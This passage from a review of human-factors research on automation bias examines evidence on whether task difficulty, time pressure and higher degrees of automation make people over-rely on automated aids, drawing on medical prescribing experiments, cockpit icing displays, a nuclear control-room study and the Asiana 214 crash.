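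The effect of the harder displays is more difficult to interpret. A number that must be compared with a remembered limit is harder to judge than a pointer in a marked zone, so people would probably miss more faults on it even when working by hand. Suppose that people catch 90% of faults by hand on the easy display and 70% on the hard one, and that automation lowers these figures to 70% and 50%. Monitoring is worse on the hard display, but automation lowers detection by 20 points on both, so over-reliance has not increased. Bailey and Scerbo's main comparison is between displays, and it does not separate the effect of a harder display from that of greater over-reliance. Their finding is still a practical warning, because a missed fault is just as dangerous whichever of the two is responsible.

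### How hard it is to check

Health-care computing researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera wanted to explain why over-reliance appears in some single tasks but not in others. They proposed that the important kind of difficulty is verification complexity, or how hard it is to check the automation. They started with 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care, including only studies whose participants could both check the automation and do the task by hand. They rated the verification complexity of each task by counting the mental steps that checking involved.

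Checking a diagnosis takes many more steps than checking a gauge, because the person has to find several readings, work out what each should be if the diagnosis is correct, and combine the results. This could explain why most of the single tasks in which Lyell and Coiera found automation bias were diagnostic. For example, there is evidence that people reading mammograms miss cancers that the software fails to mark. To check that the software has missed nothing, they have to examine the whole image themselves.

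The proposal also covers the experiments with several tasks, because Lyell and Coiera suggested that the complexity of simultaneous tasks adds up. A person with nothing else to do can easily check four gauges, but steering and managing fuel use some of the same mental capacity, so even that simple check may become too much. On this view, a hard diagnosis and a busy cockpit both cause over-reliance by taking up too much mental capacity.

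This explanation is uncertain because Lyell and Coiera rated the tasks in experiments that other people had designed for other purposes. Diagnosis differs from gauge-watching in more than the number of steps. For instance, people are often less sure of their own diagnoses than of what a gauge shows, which gives them a better reason to accept the computer's answer. Comparing different tasks across 40 studies cannot show which difference matters. The proposal also doesn't explain why most of the students with the dull task missed the failure, since their task was simple and they had no other work.

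Even sensible people can also be expected to check less when checking is slow. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 times, a five-second check is worth doing only if a missed error would waste more than about 83 minutes. For a one-minute check, the threshold is nearly 17 hours. Someone who skips the longer check will make more errors when the aid fails, but may still be relying on it only as much as its performance warrants. More errors on hard-to-check tasks therefore do not necessarily mean more over-reliance as defined here.

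The life-support simulator provides some direct evidence. Manzey and colleagues' students skipped more readings when a diagnosis was harder to verify, as Lyell and Coiera would expect, but the effect was small.

### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Lyell and Coiera then tested the effect of difficulty themselves, with several colleagues, in a prescribing experiment reported in 2017. In it, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree used a simulated system for ordering medicines. Each student worked through nine cases. Each case gave a brief patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. The students had to prescribe every medicine except those they thought were unsafe.

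In three of the cases the computer had no alerts. In another three it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. In the remaining three it failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. A student who prescribed the unsafe medicine made an omission error, and one who left out the safe medicine because of the false warning made a commission error.

The students could check any medicine in a drug reference built into the system. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that the drug reference was right if the two disagreed. In fact, the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that included them.

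The simple cases contained six pieces of information: three medicines to prescribe and three facts such as symptoms, allergies and test results. The complex cases contained 17 pieces, including eight medicines. The table shows the percentage of students who made each kind of error.

| Error and type of case | Without alerts | With wrong alerts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, 6 pieces of information | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 points |
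| Omission, 17 pieces | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 points |
| Commission, 6 pieces | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 points |
| Commission, 17 pieces | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 points |

Over-reliance was strong in both simple and complex cases. It was no stronger in the complex ones, where wrong alerts were slightly less harmful. Correct alerts were about equally useful in both, reducing omission errors by 38 points in the simple cases and 39 in the complex ones.

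The smaller increase in commission errors is partly misleading. About two-thirds of the difference arises because students left out the safe medicine more often in complex cases even without an alert (12.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% in simpler cases). The share who left it out after a false warning barely changed.

The experimenters also interrupted the students once in some of the simple cases, making them calculate a dose before they could continue. This had no significant effect on either kind of error. But the interruption was mild, and the students could see their half-finished orders on the screen when they returned. A doctor who leaves a prescription to treat another patient has much more to remember.

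These results conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitor more demanding displays less well. Either task complexity matters less than it seems to, or this experiment could not detect its effect.

### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

Lyell and colleagues suspected that their complex cases were not hard enough. Without alerts, 45.8% of the students missed the unsafe medicine in the simple cases and 48.3% in the complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the extra information did not make the error harder to find, there was little reason to expect students to depend more on the alerts.

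To check a simple case thoroughly, a student would compare each of three medicines with three facts about the patient and with the other two medicines, making 12 comparisons. A complex case, with eight medicines and nine facts, would take 100. Yet the error rates were nearly equal, which suggests that students were not working through the comparisons at all. They may have spotted a dangerous prescription mainly by recognising it, which depends on what they know about that medicine and much less on how many others are on the list.

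Another possible problem is that omission errors with wrong alerts were already too common to rise much. In the simple cases, 79% of students missed the unsafe medicine, so the figure could rise by at most 21 points. An increase within that range would still have been visible, but the figure fell.

To allow for the limited room for omission errors to rise, we can consider only the students the alerts could have harmed, those who would have found the error without them. In the simple cases these were 54.2% of the students, and the wrong alerts raised omission errors by 33.3 points, or about 62% of that group. In the complex cases the figure was about 52%. This calculation assumes that nobody who missed the error without alerts would have found it with them, which is probably not exactly true. But it gives no sign that a ceiling was hiding a larger effect in the complex cases.

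Chance is harder to rule out, because Lyell and colleagues recruited only enough students to detect a difference of 25 percentage points between wrong alerts and no alerts. They would have needed many more to test whether that difference changed between simple and complex cases. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the effect of wrong alerts on omission errors could have fallen by as much as about 23 points from simple to complex cases, or risen by as much as about 10. The experiment therefore counts against a large increase in over-reliance but is consistent with a modest one.

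More fundamentally, the experiment may have barely changed verification complexity, at least for the false warnings. To check a warning about one medicine, a student opened the reference for that medicine and compared it with the patient's history. The other medicines on the list were irrelevant unless the warning was about an interaction. A complex case had a longer history, but the check was otherwise the same, so there was little reason for commission errors to increase.

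Omission errors are a better test, because a student who gets no warning has to consider every medicine on the list. Even here, the experiment increased the number of checks but hardly changed how hard each one was. Bailey and Scerbo did the reverse, making each reading harder to judge. This may be why the two studies disagree, although they also differ in the task, the participants and whether people had a second job to do.

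An earlier medical experiment avoids one of these weaknesses. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in a series of cases, which a panel of practitioners had sorted by difficulty. According to Lyell and colleagues, the doctors were less accurate on difficult cases than on medium ones before they saw any advice, so the cases did differ in difficulty. But the doctors were no more likely to follow wrong advice on the difficult cases. Their study is probably better evidence than the prescribing experiment that difficulty alone does not increase commission errors, though it does not address omission errors.

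### Mental load and checking

Lyell and colleagues analysed the prescribing experiment twice more, first for the mental load on the students and then for how much they had checked. Both analyses are evidence against the idea that people over-rely on a computer because a task overwhelms them.

The 2018 analysis by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera showed that the students found the complex cases significantly more demanding. This partly answers the objection that the cases were too similar, since the extra information required some effort from the students even though it did not lead to more missed errors. But students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not, whereas it should have been higher if overload caused the errors.

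The lower load is consistent with these students saving effort by relying on the alerts. It does not prove it, because students who notice an unsafe medicine have the extra work of reading about the problem and deciding what to do. There was no difference in load for commission errors.

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), the same three researchers examined how much the students checked, using computer records of which drug references each student opened and for how long. Although told to double-check, students opened at least one reference in only 65% of cases, and 11 of the 120 never opened any.

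Students who opened a reference spent 33.6% of their time reading it in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. The typical simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the typical complex case 5 minutes 25 seconds, so they read for roughly 55 and 63 seconds respectively. Simple cases had three medicines and complex cases had eight, which works out to about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These figures are approximate because they combine an average from one set of cases with typical times from a larger set. They suggest that students were willing to spend a fairly fixed amount of time on checking, so they spent less on each medicine when there were more to check.

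This is the clearest sign in the prescribing research that complexity affects how people supervise a computer, which makes it more puzzling that errors did not increase. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggested that complexity may cause automation bias only above a threshold, and that both kinds of case were already above it. Testing this would require even simpler cases, such as one medicine and one fact about the patient.

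In complex cases, students were about as likely as in simple ones to open the reference that mattered, either for the unsafe medicine or for the medicine in the false warning. This suggests a simpler explanation, that they may have saved time mainly on medicines that did not worry them, which in this experiment were nearly always safe. Skipping those checks would lower the share of time spent on reading without producing more errors.

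Opening the right reference helped, but in the cases with wrong alerts, 46% of students made omission errors despite opening the reference that would have shown the medicine was unsafe. They resemble the Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. However, 35% of students made the same mistake without alerts, so some probably misread or misunderstood the reference, and the computer was not the main cause.

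The alerts themselves also reduced checking. Students spent about 34% of their time on the references with no alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who checked less made more errors when the alerts were wrong.

### Time pressure

The prescribing students had no deadline and no competing work, so they could have checked everything, which doctors and pilots often cannot do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people rely more on a computer when they are short of time, although one would expect them to.

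*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found, as expected, that people relied more on facial-recognition software when they had less time to decide whether two images showed the same person. The paper was partly about passport control, where officers may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. People in a hurry might want help because they match faces less accurately on their own. In an earlier study without software, people were about 60% accurate when they saw the images for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90% accurate when they had two seconds or more.

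*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021) found that greater time pressure did not make people depend more on an aid. They searched images of luggage with or without the aid, which was 85% reliable and mostly made mistakes by raising false alarms. Having the aid made people more willing to report that they had found something, while time pressure made them less willing.

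The luggage result also conflicts with several earlier studies by Rice and colleagues, in which a highly reliable aid could offset the harm from time pressure. The luggage researchers suggested that the much stronger time pressure in those studies may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their other suggested reasons were that the luggage aid was less reliable and that the search was easy enough for people to be more accurate without it, so it made sense for them not to depend on it much.

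Reliability may explain more of the conflict than time pressure does. If a person is right 90% of the time when unhurried and 60% when rushed, and an aid is right 85% of the time, always following the aid would make the person less accurate when unhurried and more accurate when rushed. Relying on the aid more under time pressure is then sensible. It becomes over-reliance only if people follow the aid more than their drop in accuracy justifies, for example by accepting advice they could easily see was wrong. A study that reports only an increase in reliance cannot show over-reliance.

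### Competing tasks, longer tasks and harder checks

The evidence that a more demanding job worsens over-reliance is strongest for competing tasks, although the instructions in the 1993 experiments may have exaggerated the effect. The 1996 experiment found a much smaller difference in the same direction. A late change of runway gives a crew more to do at once, so it should make them more likely to miss an automation failure.

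There is no good evidence that adding information to a task makes people over-rely on automation, although a modest effect remains possible. Pilots who choose an emergency airport using ten pieces of information instead of five may find the task harder and make more mistakes without deferring more to the computer's choice.

Verification complexity is still a plausible cause, but these experiments have not isolated it. Bailey and Scerbo changed how hard the displays were to judge, which probably also made faults harder to find by hand, and the prescribing experiment mainly changed how many things there were to check. A better test would keep the fault and the computer's message the same, vary only the number of steps needed to confirm the message, and include a comparison group that did the same task without the computer. If the computer's mistakes increased errors more when confirmation took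 more steps, that would be good evidence for Lyell and Coiera's proposal.

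## Does handing more of the work to the machine make over-reliance worse?

In at least two experiments, aids that were wrong did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only described the situation. Other experiments found no such difference, and researchers still dispute whether the pattern holds for professionals in complex workplaces.

### Stages, levels and degrees

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that automation can take over four stages of a person's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Take the example of ice on an aircraft, which can disrupt the airflow over either the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the back) and cause a stall. When automation gathers information, a sensor detects the ice and a display shows where it is. When it analyses that information, a computer calculates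 that the tailplane is about to stall. When it chooses an action, it displays an instruction to pull the nose up and retract the flaps. When it carries out the action, it makes those movements itself.

Each stage also has levels. When choosing an action, a computer could list several responses to the ice, recommend one, or announce one that it will carry out unless the pilot objects within a few seconds. Manzey and colleagues explain how researchers combine stage and level into a single measure, the degree of automation. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it handles a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

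The result ranks aids but doesn't measure the distance between them. A display that recommends a response to tailplane ice ranks above one that only names the problem, but nobody can say whether that step is larger or smaller than the next one, to an aid that moves the flaps. Some aids can't be ranked against each other at all. For example, one might identify the type of ice precisely but suggest nothing, while another gives a vague warning and lists possible responses, so the first does more of the analysis but less of the choosing.

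Real flight decks can also be hard to rank by level of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear plant operators, quote a report for the FAA on airlines that had based their policies on a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines abandoned the hierarchy because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in ways that don't fit a single ranking. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the concept of levels and argues that simpler or more elaborate versions can still help designers.

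### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

In an early study from 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy compared tools for rerouting a flight with different levels of automation. The least automated tool worked out the consequences of routes that pilots sketched themselves, while the most automated one proposed a route. Pilots who saw the computer's proposal early tended to accept it even when it was poor. An early proposal from any source can stop people from thinking of alternatives, so this apparent over-reliance may not be specific to computers.

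Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raise a similar worry about current AI in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They argue that systems meant to support a person's analysis often replace it unintentionally, which makes the person a passive supervisor. This is an argument about design, not an experimental finding.

Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment on icing is the most relevant to the cockpit. Airline pilots flew a simulator through icing with no aid or with one of two displays. The status display showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, leaving pilots to choose the response, while the command display also showed what to do. The recoveries are nearly opposite, since a pilot lowers the nose if the wing stalls and raises it if the tailplane stalls. When a display was wrong, the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

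The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with correct advice and 89% with wrong advice. Wrong advice raised the rate by about 59 percentage points, roughly five times as much as correct advice lowered it. If pilots' habits stayed the same, such an aid would stop reducing stalls overall once it was wrong about one time in six, which is close to the limit for wrong instructions in Skitka's student experiment.

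When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse with either display than with no aid, and worst with the command display. They may have trusted the command display more, or it may have given them less chance to notice the error. A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" on the status display still has to recall the right recovery, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft doesn't feel as it should. The command display removes that step. Suppose half the pilots accept a wrong message from either display, but a fifth of those who accept it from the status display notice the mistake while working out what to do. Then 40% go wrong with the status display and 50% with the command display, even though equal numbers believed the message at first.

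In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter tested a similar aid and did not replicate the difference between the two displays. Their main question was whether pilots would do better if shown the aid's confidence in each diagnosis, and the pilots did. Without a replication, the case against command displays is weaker than the 89% figure suggests, because that figure shows the danger of wrong advice in general.

In a different kind of task, simulated battlefield decisions, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best option. One version of the aid only organised the information, and three others helped to varying degrees with the choice. People decided correctly 89% of the time without an aid and 70% of the time when an aid gave them wrong advice.

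In the life-support experiment, by contrast, students followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often at every degree of automation. This may be because a diagnosis in that simulator practically determined the repair. Once a student accepted that a particular valve was leaking, a recommendation to repair it added little.

An earlier experiment with a version of the same simulator even suggests that people may check more when the automation does more of the work. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the second aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation later broke down. Manzey and colleagues caution that the time limit on the veto put the two groups under different pressure, and that practice affected the results. Still, a pilot has more reason to check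 a computer that is about to move the flaps than one that only suggests moving them.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They wanted to test whether more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. Wickens had named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

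Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, and again by how well people did, and counted two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on degree × pairs not tied on result)

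Suppose an experiment compares three icing displays, and pilots do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie. Pilots do better with the more automated display in two of the three pairs and worse in none, so tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82. The researchers averaged the tau values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
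| Main task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. The averages all fit the predicted trade-off, and the benefit in routine work is well supported. The evidence for the workload result is weaker than the published p-value of 0.056 suggests, because the test statistic printed with it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11.

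The evidence of harm is also less solid than the evidence of benefit. Of the nine experiments that tested people after a breakdown, five found worse performance at higher degrees of automation, three found almost no relationship and one found the opposite. The average differs from zero at a significance level of 0.03, but only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. That choice is defensible because they had predicted the direction in advance, but a test that allowed for either direction would give about 0.06.

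These averages don't measure how much harm automation does. Any statistically significant difference counts in full, however small, and anything else counts as a tie, even a large difference that falls just short of significance. Small experiments often fail to detect real differences, so this method may have understated the trend.

Performance after a breakdown is a poor measure of over-reliance. In these tests the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. A pilot whose icing display has gone blank knows that it has failed. If the pilot then responds slowly, the cause may be lack of practice or not having followed events, rather than belief in something false that the display showed. The two problems did not always occur together in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Only students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work, but students with any of the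 three aids accepted the wrong diagnosis.

The situation-awareness measure comes closer to over-reliance, because the researchers counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. But they also included groups that worked without automation, treating them as having the lowest degree of automation. For Manzey and colleagues' experiment, they recorded a tau of −0.71, exactly the value the formula gives when people working by hand do better than people with any of three aids and the three aids tie. The correlation therefore seems to reflect whether people had an aid at all, rather than how much the aid did.

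The meta-analysis's averages for breakdowns and awareness do not include the icing and battlefield experiments, which offer the most direct evidence about wrong advice. The icing experiment was used only for routine performance, and the battlefield experiment only for routine performance, other tasks and workload. The meta-analysis therefore does not confirm the finding that command displays are riskier when they are wrong.

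The researchers also proposed that the danger rises sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action, as it does between the status and command displays. Six experiments crossed this boundary, and the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But according to the published results, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group. In one of those two, performance suffered when the aid began carrying out actions, not when it began recommending them. The boundary makes psychological sense, because people who choose for themselves have to think about the situation, but the −0.90 average is weak evidence of where it lies.

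The meta-analysis counts against the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best. The researchers found no threshold below which designers could add automation without any drawback. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious concern.

### The nuclear control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) examined the other four and found little sign of the trade-off. One of the four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another used futuristic scenarios in a laboratory simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model might predict how people do simple work but had little support in complex settings.

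They took the figures in their summary from the meta-analysis, so they listed the icing experiment only as a success for automation in routine use. But the experiment tested professional pilots in a realistic simulator, and wrong advice harmed their performance more when it came as a command. Although a later attempt to repeat that result failed, it is still among the best evidence for the trade-off outside laboratory studies of students.

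Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and how the plant behaves. A computer system helped them follow written procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

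In each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure-relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The crew were supposed to close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the loss of coolant. Later, a new disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

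More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of the failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their measured situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but argued that the nuclear study could not fill the gap. Their main objection was that the failure was in the plant's relief valve, while the procedure system kept working as designed. In the icing example, the stuck valve corresponds to ice on the tailplane, whereas a proper test would have the display wrongly report ice on the wing. A better aid should help people deal with an equipment fault, so it is unsurprising that more automation did no harm.

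This is too narrow as a general definition of automation failure. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 also worked as designed while an engine failed, and it hid the effects of the failure from the crew. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson review three aviation events, makes the same general point. But the objection is strong for over-reliance because, unlike the autopilot, the nuclear procedure system stopped when it met a problem. As far as the scenario description shows, it never indicated that the stuck valve had closed, so crews had little chance to believe something false.

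The critics also criticized the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Crews may also have worked out by the end of the scenario what they had missed earlier, which is a good reason not to conclude that automation improved their awareness during the failure.

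Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that the complaint about their measure was unfair, since the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of awareness. Their charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but commission errors, unlike ratings of importance, at least show that someone acted on a false picture of the system.

Wickens and colleagues had good reason to doubt whether eight crews were enough, since an experiment that small can reliably detect only very large differences. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They reported a statistical power of 94% for the new analysis, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. This makes a large effect on these crews less likely, but it does not answer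 the objection that the aid never went wrong.

Another complaint was that the study had not measured routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. This omission matters for the model as a whole but not much for over-reliance, which concerns what happens when something goes wrong.

The operators' opinions fit the model better than their performance did. They reported worse cooperation with the more automated versions and more of the problems that come from being left out of the work. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight. Experienced operators may sense a danger that a few simulated failures do not reveal, but they may also dislike an unfamiliar system. Their ratings are a reason to run a better test, but they are not enough to establish that the danger is real.

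### From students to professionals

The two results can both be true, because the meta-analysis mostly covers students after the automation failed, while the nuclear study covers professionals whose aid kept working. Neither shows what happens when a highly automated aid misleads professionals in a complex control room.

Experts have knowledge that could protect them, such as an airline pilot's ability to recognise a tailplane stall by feel, when a student may have only the display to go on. But experts are also used to equipment that seldom fails, whereas each nuclear crew faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so only the first can have surprised them much. Jamieson and Skraaning answered a similar criticism by noting that the crews still varied widely in whether and when they used the block valve, which suggests that repetition had not made the task easy.

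A fair test would give licensed crews or airline pilots a long run of correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one, the same at each degree of automation. It would need a group working without the aid and many more than eight crews, which is expensive in a full-scope simulator. The failures would also have to be realistic. Fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's 2024 article appeared in the same journal. They disagreed about much else, but none argued that the usual laboratory failure, in which an aid suddenly stops working for no apparent reason, is typical of real workplaces.

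Until someone runs such a test, a designer choosing between a status display and a command display for icing has two experiments to go on. One favours the status display when the aid is wrong, and the other found no difference. A command display may still be safer if the aid is nearly always right and the pilot has only seconds to act. The case for leaving the decision to the pilot is stronger when the aid makes more mistakes and the pilot has the time and the cues to catch them.

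## What do complex aircraft and other systems in service show?

Complex automation often confuses the people who supervise it, and some crews have relied on a function without noticing that it had stopped working. But nobody has used service records to show that pilots of complex aircraft rely on automation more than pilots of simple ones do. The more automated generations of airliners have also had fewer fatal accidents.

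### Modes that change by themselves

Critics of the nuclear control-room study objected that its automation never failed. In many airliner incidents, the automation also worked as its designers intended, but the crew expected it to do something else.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied this problem on the Boeing 737-300. Its pilots can leave the climb and descent to the flight management system or dial a single heading, speed or altitude into a separate panel. The two interact, so an altitude set on the panel can stop the flight management system from following its stored route.

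One crew told Sarter and Woods about a flight on which air traffic control had kept them at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

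The automation can also change mode without a command. If a pilot selects a rate of climb that makes the speed fall too low, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed and no longer holds the selected rate. The rate of climb may then change sharply. Abbreviations on a small part of the main flight display show which modes are active, but the pilot has to look at the right time and know what each mode does.

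In a survey published in 1992, Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots at one airline about the aircraft, and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that its automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. They gave 28 reports of modes changing without a command. Pilots who had had problems with the automation were probably more likely to reply, but even if all the other pilots understood every mode and feature, about 7% of the 887 did not.

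The confusion may come partly from unfamiliarity. Only 11% of the 19 respondents who had flown another glass-cockpit aircraft said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of the 104 who had not.

Their next study, published in 1994, tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the experimenters asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 left out the essential step of disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps pushing the throttles towards take-off power even after the pilot pulls them back. The pilots were only describing the procedure, and if they had performed it, some might have felt the throttles move and held them back.

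Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Pilots with these gaps in knowledge do not necessarily over-rely on the automation, and may rely on it less if they find it unpredictable. Some of the surveyed pilots had lost confidence in the flight director after it gave commands that seemed wrong. Pilots also tended to switch from the computer to the simpler panel when they ran short of time. In the simulator, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the panel to pick up a radio course at low altitude, but 11 of them used the computer for an unplanned descent from cruise, when they had time to program it. Complexity is more likely to cause over-reliance when pilots mistakenly think they know what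 the automation is doing.

### What pilots look at

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested whether pilots notice which mode is active. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the experiment's design. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, flew for an hour in a simulator while a camera tracked their eyes. Mumaw worked for Boeing, which had an interest in how pilots used its displays.

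*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), an FAA-funded review, reports that the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode display, in glances averaging 0.4 seconds. That is roughly one glance every 16 seconds, so they were not ignoring it.

Three times during the flight, the experimenters made the display show a false mode. Each time, 10 to 12 of the pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong. This result may overstate the pilots' carelessness, because the false modes did not change how the aircraft flew. The pilots mostly watched readings such as altitude and airspeed, which remained normal.

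In another test, when the pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the system went into a mode that would not start the descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode but did nothing, and many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. Watching the altitude and speed could not have warned them, because both were normal until the aircraft reached the point where it should have descended.

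Reminding pilots to look at the mode display could have helped at most seven of the 16, because the other nine had already looked.

Other research suggests that pilots fail to notice many mode changes. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cited Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode. In one of the studies that Sarter reviewed, pilots never looked at the mode display after 40% of changes. But how much pilots look at the display varies a lot between studies. In a NASA simulator, at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12% of the flight, and the monitoring pilot looked at it about twice as often as the pilot flying.

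A second pilot may not monitor what the first one neglects. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) reports an eye-tracking study of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. With the autopilot on, both pilots looked less at the attitude indicator.

These studies are good evidence that experienced pilots miss or misunderstand modes. But they provide little evidence about the effect of complexity, because none compared the aircraft with one that had fewer modes. Pilots might check a simpler system just as little but run into problems less often.

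### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, in clear weather, after its crew lost track of the autothrottle's mode. Three of the 307 people aboard died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode to descend faster. But the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control the speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

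At 500 feet the speed was correct at 137 knots, but falling. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The airline's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at this point, but the crew continued. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by its investigators, shows that the instructor in the other seat did not call out "speed" until the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots, too late for it to climb away.

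The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. A second hidden dependency involved the flight director switches. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling the speed. The crew switched each one off during the approach, but turned the first back on before turning off the second.

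The NTSB cited complexity and reliance on automation separately. It concluded that the autothrottle and autopilot were complex and inadequately explained in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, which made a mode error more likely. It attributed the crew's poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. According to FlightGlobal, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's vice chairman, connected the two by saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems" that they did not fully understand.

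Hart's account fits the evidence well. The pilot misunderstood when the automatic speed control worked, and so depended on it when it was no longer active. If the autothrottle had always held the selected speed, the same inattention would probably have been harmless. Asiana 214 is therefore the strongest evidence among these accidents that system complexity can lead to over-reliance.

But confusion about the mode cannot fully explain the crash, since the airspeed indicator showed the speed falling, and a pilot can read it without understanding modes. The crew also had far less time than the China Airlines captain had in 1985, because descending from 500 feet to 90 at 1,200 feet a minute takes only about 20 seconds.

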